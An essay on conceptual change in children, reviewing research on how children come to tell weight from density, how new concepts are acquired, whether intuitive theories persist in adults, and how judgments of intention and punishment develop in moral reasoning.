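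Kloos and colleagues tested this explanation with ten cubes of a similar design. Five were half as dense as water and five were twice as dense. The cubes weighed between 30 and 503 grams. The lightest would float and the heaviest would sink, but at each of three weights in between (77, 123 and 197 grams), one cube would float and another would sink. The experimenter asked 58 children aged 2 to 9 and 21 adults to predict which cubes would float and which would sink, first in pairs and then singly. In the pairs, the cube that would sink was never the heavier one. Participants judged 75% of the cubes correctly when holding them singly, but only 66% of the same cubes when holding them in pairs.

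This difference was reliable only for the adults and for children aged 6 or over. The younger children did no better with single cubes, perhaps because these always came last. In a second experiment with only single cubes, 4- and 5-year-olds were correct 70% of the time, while 2- and 3-year-olds were at chance.

Holding two cubes might be more demanding than holding one. To check this, the researchers gave 4- and 5-year-olds two kinds of pair. When the heavier cube was also the denser one, the children judged 72% of the pairs correctly. When weight was no guide to density, they judged 46% correctly, still above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that pairs are not too hard in themselves. But a child could get the easier pairs right by weight alone, as they acknowledge, so this result doesn't show that children can attend to density in pairs.

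Much of this evidence fits both accounts. Smith and colleagues had also found that children do better with single objects than with pairs, and had explained this partly by what each task makes noticeable. On their view, a 5-year-old's concept includes *heavy for its size*, so a task that brings this out should produce correct answers. A child who judges floating correctly can use that idea but may not yet have a separate concept of density.

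The adults' mistakes show that errors alone can't prove a concept is undifferentiated, because an adult who misjudges a pair of cubes may still know that weight and density are different. For this reason the 1985 test also requires evidence about how a person uses the two ideas in generalisations and explanations. Kloos and colleagues explain less of that evidence. When a child says that a grain of rice weighs nothing, for example, there is no difference in density to distract the child from a difference in weight. They could explain the older children's answers by longer experience, but then something lasting has changed in those children, and it is not clear why we shouldn't call it a concept.

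Kloos and colleagues are more persuasive about perception. When two objects weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier to both adults and children. Kloos and colleagues cite this illusion as evidence that density affects how heavy a thing feels when lifted, whereas Smith and colleagues assumed that people can't directly feel how heavy a thing is for its size. If Kloos and colleagues are right, a 4-year-old might tell sinkers from floaters partly by feel, without reasoning about weight and size. The illusion may also explain why some children said that the smaller, denser cylinder weighed more. If it does, the influence of density on children's judgements of weight is weaker evidence about their concepts.

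The two accounts also make different predictions about a child's promise to give away the heavy blocks. If Smith and colleagues are right, the promise will become more definite once the child distinguishes weight from density, because the child can then say which one "heavy" meant. If Kloos and colleagues are right, learning makes people harder to mislead, but a misleading enough situation can still change which blocks even an adult gives away.

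### Later evidence

Later work supports the claim that young children have separate beliefs about size and weight. Kloos and Somerville (2001), in *Providing impetus for conceptual change*, asked preschoolers which of two toy submarines would sink faster. Most expected a bigger one to sink faster than a smaller one of the same weight, and a heavier one to sink faster than a lighter one of the same size. Only the belief about weight is correct. After watching demonstrations with weighted baby-food jars, some children changed their minds about size. Some of those children also refined their belief about weight, which suggests that the two beliefs were connected.

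The age at which children first respond to density remains uncertain. In Kloos's 2008 experiment, 3-year-olds did better than chance at judging whether objects would float, but the 2- and 3-year-olds in the 2010 experiments did not. Both studies tested only a few children this young.

The age at which children fully separate density from weight probably varies even more. TERC's *Distinguishing heavier from heavier kind of material* reports interviews with American children at the start of third grade, when most are about 8. Fewer than 20% were consistently right in three comparisons like those in the 1985 verbal task. In that earlier task, 75% of the 8- and 9-year-olds made no mistakes. The newer comparisons may have been harder, because they included a thin sliver of brass against a large chunk of aluminium, and two slivers too light to tell apart by feel. But the 75% figure comes from 12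 children at one private school, so it can't be assumed to be typical. Teaching does not guarantee the change, since a curriculum that Smith and others tested in *Using Conceptual Models to Facilitate Conceptual Change* helped only some children to distinguish weight from density.

The most informative later results compare children's predictions with their explanations. *Hands-On Exploration of Cubes' Floating and Sinking Benefits Children's Subsequent Buoyancy Predictions* (van Schaik, Slim and colleagues, 2020) reports a study by Franse and others in which most 4- and 5-year-olds guessed whether cubes would float, while most children aged 6 or over combined weight and volume to predict it. But when asked why the cubes would float or sink, most of the children mentioned only weight.

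Van Schaik and colleagues then gave 191 children, from kindergarten to third grade, five minutes to experiment with either ten cubes or ten everyday objects in a basin of water. The cubes differed only in weight and volume, whereas the objects, which included a spoon, a marble and a toy boat, also differed in many other ways. The children who played with the cubes were better at predicting whether new cubes would float and more likely to combine weight and volume correctly, but their explanations were not clearly better.

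Kohn described this kind of gap as one between implicit and explicit understanding. The gap also fits the 1985 account, in which children can use *heavy for its size* before they recognise it as a property distinct from weight. A 6-year-old's explanations often give us reason to doubt that the child has a concept of density, even if we might infer one from how the child sorts cubes.

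## How are new concepts built, and do the old ones survive?

Many children who judge blocks by weight at 5 have a separate concept of density a few years later. In 1975 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning can't explain such a change. If learning means guessing what a word stands for and checking the guess against examples, a child learning "dense" has to guess "heavy for its size" or something equivalent. To make that guess, the child must already have the concept, and so is only learning a word for it.

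### Fodor's objection

Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, breaks Fodor's argument for innate concepts into three premises. The first is that all learning consists of forming and confirming hypotheses. The second is that the learner can form new concepts for these hypotheses only by combining old ones logically, as *bachelor* combines *unmarried* and *man*. The third is that most concepts we express with a single simple word, such as *dog* or *cancer*, have no such definition. Fodor concluded that nobody learns these concepts, so they must be innate. By Carey's count, the Oxford English Dictionary contains over 500,000 of them.

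Carey accepts that most of these concepts have no definition but rejects the other two premises. One of her counterexamples is the indigo bunting, a songbird that migrates by the stars. The star nearest to north changes over thousands of years, so evolution can't have built in the knowledge of which star it is. The nestling watches the night sky turn and memorises the stars around the point that stays still. If it grows up in a planetarium whose sky turns around a different point, it later steers by that point. The nestling learns *north* without choosing between hypotheses or assembling the concept from simpler ideas.

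The bunting's representation of north is closer to perception than to thought, but Carey thinks people gain some concepts almost as easily. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time can form the concept *same kind of animal as that one*. The animal's appearance helps the person recognise others but doesn't define the kind, so they could later discover that this one was a mutant raccoon. This is much like Kripke's account of naming a sample.

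The philosopher Georges Rey replies that such a person must have possessed the concept all along, since anyone who acquires a concept already had the potential to have it. On his view, learning only makes the concept available for use. Carey answers that it is true in this sense that everyone possesses every concept they will ever acquire, but that this explains nothing. Her notion of possession is also the one that matters for goals, because people can only aim at what they can already think about. She concedes that Rey could be right about arithmetic if infants have enough innate logic to construct the numbers from it.

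### Bootstrapping

Learning the concept *kangaroo* is easy because the learner already expects animals to come in kinds. A young child has no comparable expectation to build on when learning about density, or about life in the biological sense. To explain these harder cases, Carey proposes a process she calls Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Her main example is how children learn to count.

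Infants can keep track of three or four objects individually and roughly estimate larger numbers, but they cannot represent exactly seven. In Carey's account, a toddler first memorises "one, two, three, four" and so on as a string of sounds. These words are placeholders, symbols that the child can put in the right order without knowing what they stand for. Over many months the child learns what "one" means, then "two", then "three". The child then notices an analogy between the list and sets of objects, in which moving to the next word corresponds to adding one object. By extending this to the rest of the list, the child learns that "seven" means one more than six.

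A child partway through this process might sincerely agree to take only four biscuits and then grab a handful, because the child accepted the rule before having an exact concept of four.

Carey thinks physics students learn in a similar way. According to lecture notes from the University of Warwick, she holds that they learn how force, mass and acceleration are related before they can define any of them in terms they already understand. Analogies, diagrams and thought experiments then give the symbols content. The density curriculum that Smith and others tested used a model of this kind, in which objects were boxes filled with dots. The number of boxes stood for size, the total number of dots for weight, and the number of dots in each box for density. Going from four boxes of three dots to eight raises the total from 12 dots to 24, but each box still contains three.

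This may not fully answer Fodor. A child apparently must already have the thought *one more* to see that the next number word means one more object. Rey also asks why the child generalises this way rather than in some bizarre way that fits the same examples, such as counting normally up to some point and differently afterwards. Carey replies that psychologists can discover which generalisations people favour without having to justify those generalisations. That reply is reasonable, but bootstrapping is still more convincing as a description of how children learn to count than as proof that they gain thoughts they could never have put together before.

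In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, Carey agrees with the psychologist Alison Gopnik that bootstrapping is not the only source of new concepts. People may also form a concept by inferring a hidden cause from statistical patterns.

### A new category or rearranged pieces?

Michelene Chi's claim that students put heat in the wrong basic category is part of a more general account, in which the hardest learning is moving a concept from one category to another. Her later work focuses on the distinction between direct and emergent processes. In a direct process, an identifiable agent causes a result, as when a person pushes a cart. In an emergent process, a pattern results from many similar interactions that nothing directs. For example, hot coffee cools because its molecules collide with others at random, and the faster ones lose energy on average.

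Students who lack the category of emergent processes will fit whatever they hear about heat into the wrong category. Chi therefore recommends teaching the new category directly and then moving the concept of heat into it. She and James Slotta advise teachers not to build on students' misconceptions, because "there is no tenable pathway between distinct ontological conceptions".

diSessa (2017), in *Conceptual Change in a Microcosm*, quotes this advice in order to reject it. He thinks people have hundreds of the small, separate ideas from which they put together their answers, and he calls them p-prims (short for phenomenological primitives). One is that more effort produces a greater result. Another is that things out of balance tend to return to balance. A p-prim is neither true nor false in general. The idea that things move in the direction we push them works well for a chair at rest and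 badly for a rolling ball. Learning physics largely means changing which ideas we use in which situations and how we combine them.

His evidence comes from six high school students who spent three hours studying how things warm up and cool down. The aim was for them to learn Newton's law of cooling:

dT/dt = k(Tₐ − T)

Here T is the temperature of an object, Tₐ is the temperature of its surroundings, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose k is 0.1 per minute, and someone puts milk at 5 °C in a room at 25 °C. The milk warms by 2 °C a minute at first, but by only 1 °C a minute when it reaches 15 °C.

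After the students had measured this slowing, the teacher asked them to explain it. One student suggested that liquids like to be in equilibrium, so when they are far from it "they sort of freak out" and work harder to get there, then calm down as they approach it. The others laughed but adopted the explanation. They later dropped the talk of effort and feelings and concluded that the difference in temperature drives the rate of change, which is Newton's law, though nobody had taught it to them. diSessa argues that the student had combined two p-prims, one about balance and one about effort, both of which diSessa had already found in research on how people think about motion.

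Chi's advice therefore seems too strong, since these students reached a correct law by treating water as an agent. The case is weaker evidence against Carey. Newton's law of cooling involves temperature and time but not heat, so the students may have learned an important regularity without distinguishing heat from temperature. diSessa also chose this class after searching three similar ones for models that students had invented themselves. He found two, this one and another that was wrong. He claims only that such learning is possible.

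diSessa and Sherin (1998), in *What changes in conceptual change?*, raise a more basic problem. In one of Carey's experiments, 6-year-olds heard that dogs and flowers both have something called golgi inside them, and some then said that inanimate objects have it too. Carey inferred that they lacked the concept *living thing*. diSessa and Sherin ask how we know that even adults have a single mental structure behind that phrase. For quantities such as force, they propose replacing "concept" with "coordination class", a collection of strategies for reading one type of information from different situations. Someone might read the force correctly when a book lies on a table and incorrectly when a coin is in the air. If evaluative concepts work like this, learning could change a person's verdicts in some situations and leave the rest as they were.

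### Facts without the concepts

The best evidence that gathering facts is not enough to build new concepts comes from Johnson and Carey's study of ten people with Williams syndrome, who were 10 to 32 years old, with an average age of 24. Johnson and Carey matched each person with a normally developing child who had a similar score on a vocabulary test, and added a comparison group of nine 6-year-olds.

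The two sets of tasks sometimes included almost the same question. In one, the experimenter said people have an organ called an omentum and asked what else has one. Knowing that other animals resemble people is enough to answer this. In the other, the experimenter said dogs have a golgi. To infer that people have one too, the participant has to think of people as one kind of animal among many. In other conceptual tasks, the experimenter asked what is alive, what happens when someone dies, and whether surgery could turn a raccoon into a skunk.

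| Result | Williams syndrome | Matched children | 6-year-olds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Factual tasks* | | | |
| Average number of animals named | 14.4 | 14.8 | 8.0 |
| Bodily properties attributed to animals | 95% | 97% | 80% |
| *Conceptual tasks* | | | |
| Inanimate things judged not alive | 53% | 86% | 83% |
| Participants who inferred that people have a golgi | 20% | 70% | 11% |
| Answers at the most advanced level, all conceptual tasks | 15% | 55% | 23% |

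The interviews about death show the difference. People with Williams syndrome mentioned heaven more often than the matched children did (70% against 40%) and mentioned the body's decay about as often. But most of them described death as going away or falling into something like sleep, whereas the matched children tended to say that the person stops moving or thinking, or that the body stops working.

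In the normally developing children, factual and conceptual scores rose together, even after Johnson and Carey allowed for age. We therefore could not tell from these children alone whether conceptual understanding is more than a large stock of facts. The results for participants with Williams syndrome distinguish conceptual understanding from factual knowledge. None of these participants reached the most advanced level on more than two of the seven conceptual measures.

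The groups were small, and some of the measures didn't separate younger from older children well. The 6-year-olds, for example, did almost as well as the older children at judging inanimate things not alive. Older people with Williams syndrome did somewhat better on the conceptual tasks than younger ones, and Johnson and Carey suggest that learning facts can eventually produce some of the right answers without the concepts behind them. The study also doesn't show how children acquire the concepts. diSessa could accept that facts are not enough, because he thinks a learner must also reorganise many small ideas.

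### What building a concept demands

Carey, Zaitchik and Bascandziev, in *Theories of Development*, think that part of what people with Williams syndrome lack is executive function, a group of abilities that includes holding information in mind, suppressing an automatic response and switching between rules. Eliza could be puzzled by statues only because she kept two thoughts in mind at once and noticed that they conflicted.

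Zaitchik, Carey and a colleague tested 79 children aged 5 to 7. In one task, the children pressed a button on the same side of the screen as a heart but on the opposite side from a flower. When hearts and flowers were mixed, they had to remember both rules and resist pressing on the flower's side. Scores on this and a similar task predicted how well the children understood life, death and the body, even after the researchers controlled for vocabulary.

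This may be because executive function helps children build the new concepts, or only because it helps them use concepts they already have. Carey and colleagues accept that it at least helps children use them. When college students have to answer quickly, they make some of the same mistakes as young children, such as denying that plants are alive.

Bascandziev, Zaitchik and Carey taught 82 six-year-olds how the organs of the body work together, to find out whether executive function also helps with building concepts. The two lessons never used the words "alive" or "dead", yet the children improved in interviews about life and death as well as the body. They also learned some unrelated facts, for example that crickets have ears on their legs. Children with better executive function gained more in their understanding of biology but did not learn the unrelated facts any faster. Vocabulary predicted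 how well children learned those facts.

We would expect this pattern if building concepts requires something that memorising facts does not. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers could not assign executive function at random, and children with more of it might also be better at expressing new knowledge in the final interviews. The measure of executive function was partly a count of how many animals a child could name, which Johnson and Carey had used as a test of factual knowledge. But if the measure had mainly reflected knowledge of animals, it should also have predicted how well children learned the facts about crickets.

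### Do the old concepts survive?

Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked whether people's naive theories survive after they learn scientific ones. If they do, adults should take longer to confirm that the Earth goes round the Sun than that the Moon goes round the Earth; otherwise, the two should take equally long. The difference is expected because children start out believing that the Sun goes round the Earth.

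Scientific American reports that in their main study, published in 2012, 150 college students judged whether 200 statements from fields including astronomy, genetics and evolution were true or false. Half of the statements conflicted with intuition, and the students were slower and less accurate on those. Occidental College's *Science fact or fiction* quotes the paper's conclusion that scientific knowledge "serves to mask, rather than replace, one's initial intuitions".

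Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, found the same result in two experiments with new statements about life and matter. In both, students took a little over a second to correctly judge statements such as "air has weight" and about 120 milliseconds less for ones such as "bricks have weight".

In one of these experiments, 138 students took a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter halfway through. It explained the science and corrected common mistakes. Their accuracy on counterintuitive statements about the topic they had studied rose from 81% to 92%. They also answered faster, but their speed improved about as much on the topic they had not studied, so that gain probably came from practice. The tutorial apparently helped students reject the intuitive answer but did not stop it from occurring to them.

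The delay also appears in people who have known the science for a long time. Science professors are slower and less accurate on counterintuitive statements, and biologists take longer to confirm that plants are alive than that animals are. Shtulman and a colleague compared 104 adults averaging about 20 years old with 48 averaging 65. They found that intuitive theories persist more than forty years after people learn the scientific ones.

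Several brain-imaging studies give similar evidence. Shtulman and Young report that when people answer counterintuitive questions correctly, they show more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Researchers associate these areas with noticing errors and suppressing responses. This suggests that people are suppressing something, but the scans can't show whether it is an old concept, a single false belief or a loose association.

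Reaction times have the same limitation. Someone who hesitates over "clouds have weight" may still have the childhood concept of weight as how heavy a thing feels. But a cloud is also an unusual example of something heavy, and people are generally slower with unusual examples. They take longer to agree that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, though nobody concludes from this that they once had a different concept of birds. Shtulman and Young paired the same phrases, such as "has weight", with both intuitive and counterintuitive subjects, but a cloud is still a less typical example of something heavy than a brick is.

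Studies of older people provide better evidence. Patients with early Alzheimer's disease, which weakens executive function, are more likely than young adults to say that the Sun is alive, even when they have plenty of time to think. Carey and colleagues also describe healthy elderly people who said more often than young adults that inanimate things that move are alive, yet understood death and the body's organs just as well. They seem to have kept the biological theory while the childhood answer became harder to suppress.

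None of this contradicts Carey's claim that an undifferentiated concept has no role in the theory that replaces it, because the same person can have both theories, much as Kuhn's bilingual historian knows two lexicons. But the historian chooses which lexicon to use, whereas the students in these experiments seem to think of the intuitive answer whether they want to or not. diSessa's account easily explains this, because he holds that learning seldom removes old ideas but changes when people use them.

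An evaluation formed with an old concept could persist in the same way. Suppose a child decides to protect everything that is alive, and later learns that plants are alive. As an adult, the person may sincerely defend the wider rule when asked, but in a hurry may still rescue the dog and not think of the tree.

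## Do children's moral concepts change in the same way?

Jean Piaget studied children's moral judgments as well as their ideas about weight. He told them pairs of stories, such as one about a child who makes a large ink stain by accident and another about a child who makes a tiny one on purpose. In 1932 he reported that most children under about 10 thought the child who did more damage was naughtier, even if that child meant no harm. Older children, like adults, judged by what each child had meant to do.

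Piaget thought the children's concept of wrongness had changed. On his account, a young child thinks an act is wrong because adults forbid it. Adults usually punish children when something bad has happened, so the child learns to judge by results. As children cooperate more with others their own age, they learn to see things from other people's point of view and form a new idea of wrongness, based on what people owe one another. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg later developed this theory. If the theory is right, a 5-year-old who promises not to be naughty is promising something different from a 10-year-old who uses the same words.

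Children may instead keep the same concept of wrongness and learn more about when it applies, which would be enrichment. Or the change may be outside the moral domain. A child may already think that intentions matter but find it hard to work out what someone intended, or to keep that intention in mind when looking at a broken cup.

### Accidents and failed attempts

Research on adults suggested a way to tell these possibilities apart. Suppose two nannies each thoughtlessly leave a baby in a locked car on a hot day. In one car the vents happen to stay open and the baby is fine, but in the other they close and the baby dies. Adults tend to say that the nannies acted equally wrongly, but that the second deserves much more punishment. The psychologist Fiery Cushman concluded that adults make moral judgments by two processes. One depends on who caused the harm, and the other on what that person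 intended or knew. Adults rely almost entirely on the second process to judge wrongness, but on both to decide punishment.

Cushman, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, looked for the same difference in children. They tested 293 children aged 4 to 8 at the Museum of Science in Boston. Each child heard one story about an accident and one about a failed attempt. In one accident story, Jack throws a ball towards the box where it belongs, but it breaks his mother's mirror. In one failed attempt, Cliff throws a ball at the mirror, but it lands in the box. The experimenter checked that the child knew what each boy had wanted and what had happened, then asked whether the boy should be punished and whether he was "a bad, naughty boy". About half the children heard the punishment question first.

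The story that children heard first affected how they judged the next one, so the clearest results come from each child's very first answer:

| Story | Said the character was naughty | Said the character deserved punishment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accident | 34% | 53% |
| Failed attempt | 77% | 56% |

Like adults, the children gave more weight to intentions when judging naughtiness and more weight to outcomes when judging punishment. Adding the differences in the two rows gives a gap of 19 + 21 = 40 percentage points between the two judgments. Cushman and colleagues found no gap at age 4, but a gap of 26 points at 5, 36 at 6, 42 at 7 and 46 at 8.

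Over the same years, children became much more willing to excuse accidents, but their judgments of failed attempts hardly changed. When the attempt came first, about 70% of children at every age condemned it.

The results for the 4-year-olds are the least certain. The researchers discarded 28% of their answers because the children had misunderstood or forgotten part of the story, compared with 2% at age 8. Including those answers made little difference to the percentages, but the task was clearly hard for children this young. The 4-year-olds also took some account of intentions. They condemned accidents 59% of the time, while other 4-year-olds in a preliminary study condemned deliberate harm 90% of the time.

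### Does a new idea of wrongness come first?

Cushman and colleagues compared two explanations of these results. According to the constraint hypothesis, young children do not distinguish between being naughty and deserving punishment. They then acquire a new concept of wrongness, based on the state of mind behind an act, and this concept begins to limit what they are willing to punish. According to the parallel hypothesis, children simply get better at understanding other minds or at weighing two facts at once. Judgments of naughtiness and punishment require these abilities equally, so they should change together.

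The constraint hypothesis predicts that older children punish accidents less *because* they no longer consider them naughty. If so, age should make little difference to punishment once we allow for each child's answer about naughtiness. The researchers tested this with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables a third accounts for. Answers about naughtiness accounted for 98% of the link between age and punishment, while answers about punishment accounted for only 27% of the link between age and naughtiness. When the researchers used only the first story, the figures were 75% and 28%.

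The order of the questions affected the children's judgments about punishment. When the question about punishment came first, 52% said that the character who had caused an accident deserved punishment, compared with 30% when they had just answered the question about naughtiness. The order had almost no effect on whether they called the character naughty (24% when the punishment question came first, 27% when the naughtiness question did). This pattern appeared in children aged 5 and above but not in 4-year-olds.

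These results are hard to explain if the two judgments develop together for the same reasons. But the mediation analysis is weaker evidence than its percentages make it seem. It compares different children at a single time, so it can't show that any child changed one judgment before the other. Age also predicted punishment less strongly than naughtiness to begin with, and a weaker link is easier to account for. Children of every age gave the same answer to both questions about 80% of the time, so the evidence for two concepts comes from a minority of the answers. This agreement doesn't show that children have only one concept, because a child who excuses an accident has no reason to punish it.

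The 4-year-olds' judgments meet part of the test that Smith and colleagues used to identify an undifferentiated concept of weight and density. Intentions and outcomes both influenced the judgments, and the children did not use either for only one of the questions. However, the test also requires evidence from generalisations and explanations, which Cushman and colleagues did not collect.

Outcomes still affect how adults punish, so the later stage also looks less like a clean split. Cushman and colleagues therefore reject Piaget's claim that a new moral concept replaces the old one. Childhood ideas about physics can also survive in adults, but an adult who hesitates over whether clouds have weight knows which answer is right. By contrast, many adults sincerely believe that the nanny whose baby died deserves more punishment, and philosophers still argue about whether luck should matter in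 this way.

Suppose a family has a rule that naughty children get no dessert. A 4-year-old may think the rule obviously applies to Jack, who broke a mirror by accident. At 8, the same child may think Jack wasn't naughty but still deserves some punishment. The child then has to decide whether the rule was about being naughty or about deserving punishment, though its wording hasn't changed.

It is also unclear why 4-year-olds condemn failed attempts if they have no concept of wrongness based on intention. Cushman and colleagues tentatively suggest that young children react to certain kinds of act, such as pushing someone, much as they react to bad results. This reaction could lead a child to condemn Cliff but would give no reason to excuse Jack. The evidence conflicts, since young children in one study mostly said it was wrong to hit a person who could not feel hurt, but in another they mostly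 said it was fine to hit an animal that liked it. If 4-year-olds are instead responding to malice, they already use people's intentions to condemn them and only have to learn to use intentions to excuse them, which is a smaller change than the constraint hypothesis implies.

### Does the wording of the question create the shift?

In *The influence of intention, outcome and question-wording*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew (2016) argued that psychologists had underestimated young children. They repeated two well-known studies by Charles Helwig, Philip Zelazo and their colleagues, in which even adults had judged wrongness almost entirely by outcomes. In one story, Kevin wants to scare his friend Rob with a tarantula but gives him a puppy by mistake. The original question was "Is it okay for Kevin to give Rob a puppy?", and people might say yes to this without approving of what Kevin meant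 to do.

The researchers told four such stories to 138 children aged 4 to 8 and 31 adults. They asked the original question about two of the stories, and asked whether the character was "good, bad or just okay" about the other two. Participants judged by outcome 96% of the time with the original question and 26% with the new one. With the new question, 4- and 5-year-olds gave about equal weight to intentions and outcomes, and children from age 5 or 6 relied mainly on intentions.

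This can't explain Cushman and colleagues' results, because they had already asked about the character rather than the act. To see whether it affects the gap between wrongness and punishment, we need to compare the two judgments each participant made about the same story. Nobes and colleagues report these pairs, and the table shows how common each combination was with the new question.

| Wrongness judged by | Punishment judged by | Age 4–5 | Age 5–6 | Age 7–8 | Adults |
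| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intention | Intention | 46% | 44% | 63% | 79% |
| Outcome | Outcome | 36% | 20% | 8% | 10% |
| Intention | Outcome | 8% | 27% | 22% | 9% |
| Outcome | Intention | 10% | 9% | 7% | 2% |

If children judge wrongness by intention while still partly judging punishment by outcome, the combination in the third row should be more common than its reverse in the fourth. The two were about equally common among the youngest children, but the third was three times as common as the fourth among 5- and 6-year-olds. The gap appears at about the same age as in the Boston study, so the new wording moves the shift earlier but does not remove the gap. Nobes and colleagues did not draw this conclusion, and they saw no evidence that outcomes influenced adults' judgments of punishment more than their judgments of wrongness.

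Another of their results raises more doubt about what the gap means. When participants judged punishment by outcome, the experimenter asked whether the character's parents should tell the character off if they found out what he or she had been trying to do. The 4- and 5-year-olds then switched to judging by intention 72% of the time, and the adults 93% of the time. Many participants may have been thinking about what parents would do if they saw the damage but didn't know the intention. If so, a child could have a single moral concept and still answer the two questions differently, by giving their own opinion about naughtiness but predicting what parents would do about punishment. Four-year-olds might show no gap because they do not yet consider what parents know. But the follow-up question also reminded participants of the intention, which alone may have changed their answers.

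Findings on the effect of question order also conflict directly. In a further experiment, Nobes and colleagues found that people relied more on intentions when the question about punishment came first, whereas children in Boston had done so when it came second. This conflict weakens one of the two main tests of the constraint hypothesis.

### Remembering, inferring and punishing

Several studies have made it easier for children to use what they know about intentions. *The Development of Intention-Based Morality* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Engelhardt, 2017) reports two experiments, with 75 and 99 participants. Just before participants made their judgments, the researchers asked them what the character had intended and corrected any mistakes. In the second experiment, the researchers also told them that the character had been careful. Even the 4- and 5-year-olds now relied mainly on intentions.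 With both changes, children from the age of 5 or 6 judged punishment as adults did.

Some judgments that seem to be based on outcomes may be based on perceived carelessness. In the second experiment, 4- to 6-year-olds said the character had been careless in about a third of their answers, although the experimenter had just told them the opposite. But the reminders and the information about care helped participants of all ages about equally, so they do not explain why younger children differ from older ones. Adults still relied more on intentions than children did when judging whether someone was good or bad. Nobes and colleagues conclude that a "weak" shift remains, in which young children give outcomes more weight than adults do but do not judge mainly by them.

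They also think their results contradict the order of development that Cushman proposed. Children reached the adult level earlier for punishment than for wrongness, whereas under the constraint hypothesis, judgments of wrongness should change first. But this comparison may be misleading. If adults also judge punishment partly by outcome, children need to change less to match them. The two scales also differed, since only the one for wrongness had a neutral midpoint.

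Working out what someone intended can be difficult in itself. In *The ontogeny of intent-based normative judgments*, Proft and Rakoczy (2019) told 70 five-year-olds, 70 seven-year-olds and 48 adults about people who broke rules without meaning to. In one story, blue fertiliser will kill Grandma's flowers. Kathrin trips and knocks a box of it onto them. Maja deliberately pours blue fertiliser on them from a yellow box that she thinks contains the right kind. Adults excused the two equally, but children were more willing to excuse the person who tripped.

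To excuse Maja, a child has to infer from her false belief that she didn't mean to harm the flowers, and then use that conclusion to judge her. Proft and Rakoczy found that 5-year-olds could often make the first inference when asked directly. Another group of 5-year-olds said whether each character had acted intentionally and heard the correct answer before judging her. These children excused characters with false beliefs as much as characters who had accidents. A short prompt is unlikely to have given them a new concept of wrongness, so this part of development seems to lie outside the moral domain. The study doesn't measure the gap between wrongness and punishment, because the researchers combined children's answers about the two into one score.

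*Conceptual continuity in the development of intent-based moral judgment* (Margoni and Surian, 2020) found that even 3-year-olds could judge by intention in a simplified task, after practice in producing answers. It concludes that moral concepts do not change at about 4. But a child who can use intentions when given help may still lack a concept of wrongness that makes them central, just as a child who sometimes judges heaviness for size may lack a concept of density. The change also extends beyond blame. *Children's intention-based moral judgments of helping agents* (Margoni and Surian, 2017), a study of 404 children aged 4 to 8, found a similar shift in judgments of people who helped or tried to help. Children gave credit for failed attempts to help before they condemned failed attempts to harm. A general improvement in memory or in understanding minds would not obviously produce that difference.

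Most of these studies asked for opinions about invented characters. But in *Cognitive and affective processes in children's third-party punishment*, Arini, Bocarejo Aljure and colleagues (2025) let 123 children aged 5 to 11 in Colombia and Spain punish players in an online spaceship game. The players were recordings, but 90% of the children believed they were real. The children could hear what the players intended. One player tried to share ten bombs equally but took seven by mistake, and another tried to take seven but accidentally shared them equally. Children could ban a player for anything from a minute to a day.

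Arini and colleagues found that children aged 7 or under punished accidents about as severely as failed attempts to misbehave, while older children punished the failed attempts more. On a six-point scale, where 1 meant no ban, the older children's average punishment for unfair sharing was 3.15 for a failed attempt and 2.65 for an accident. The team calls this evidence preliminary because the sample was small. An earlier study found that even 15-year-olds based their punishments on outcome, but its participants had to decide in advance how they would respond to various offences, which is probably harder than reacting to one they have just seen.

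The game also shows that parents' inability to see intentions can't fully explain why children judge punishment by outcome. The children set the punishment themselves and had heard the players say what they meant to do, yet the younger ones still did not punish bad intentions more than bad results.

Children's shift from judging by outcomes to judging by intentions therefore probably combines two kinds of change. The age at which it appears depends so much on reminders, wording and the difficulty of the story that much of the change must lie outside the moral domain. The growing gap between children's judgments of naughtiness and of deserved punishment is better evidence of differentiation. The gap still appears with the new wording, but results on question order conflict, so it is unclear whether a new concept of wrongness produced it.

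### Moral rules and conventions

Piaget and Kohlberg also thought that young children confuse morality with convention. A convention is a rule that a group could easily have made differently, such as the rule against wearing pyjamas to school. The psychologists Elliot Turiel and Judith Smetana challenged this view. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children aged 3 or 4 typically say that hitting would be wrong even where no rule forbids it, and even if adults allowed it. Preschoolers also consider moral offences more serious than breaches of convention.

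A 3-year-old who thinks hitting would be wrong even with an adult's permission already has some idea of wrongness that does not depend on authority. This is a problem for the idea that young children learn what is wrong mainly from what adults punish. Young children might still not distinguish being wrong from deserving punishment, because they could think that hitting deserves punishment whether or not anyone forbids it.

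Children also treat excuses differently for harm and for broken conventions. If someone moves a king two squares in chess, it is reasonable to say "You can't do that" even if the player doesn't know the rules, because this corrects the move without blaming the player. Proft and Rakoczy compared the ruined flowers with stories about arbitrary rules, such as one that allowed only blue paint on a picture of an elephant. Children and adults both gave intentions more weight when someone suffered harm than when someone used green paint. The 5-year-olds made this distinction only for accidents, since they did not reliably excuse people with false beliefs in either kind of story. In an earlier study, 3- and 4-year-olds did not protest when someone without a free choice did something harmful, but they still objected when such a person broke a convention.

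None of this shows one concept splitting into two. Children may have an undifferentiated concept of a rule before age 3, but they can't yet answer the questions that would reveal it. Experiments with infants don't settle the matter. In some, infants preferred puppets that helped others over puppets that hindered them, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that researchers disagree about whether these findings can be replicated and how they relate to later moral judgment. From about 3, learning which rules are moral and which are conventional looks like enrichment. A child who discovers that forks go on the left has learned a new convention, but still thinks about hitting the same way.

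### From equal shares to merit and need

Children's views about fairness seem to change more. When William Damon interviewed children in the 1970s, those aged about 5 or 6 often insisted that everyone should get the same. Somewhat older children argued that people who had worked harder should get more, and by about 8 many also considered who needed more. Suppose three children earn 12 coins by making bracelets, and one of them made half the bracelets. A child who believes in equal shares would give each of them 4 coins. A child who believes in merit would give 6 to the one who made the most and split the rest between the other two. A child who considers need might give extra to someone who can't afford lunch.

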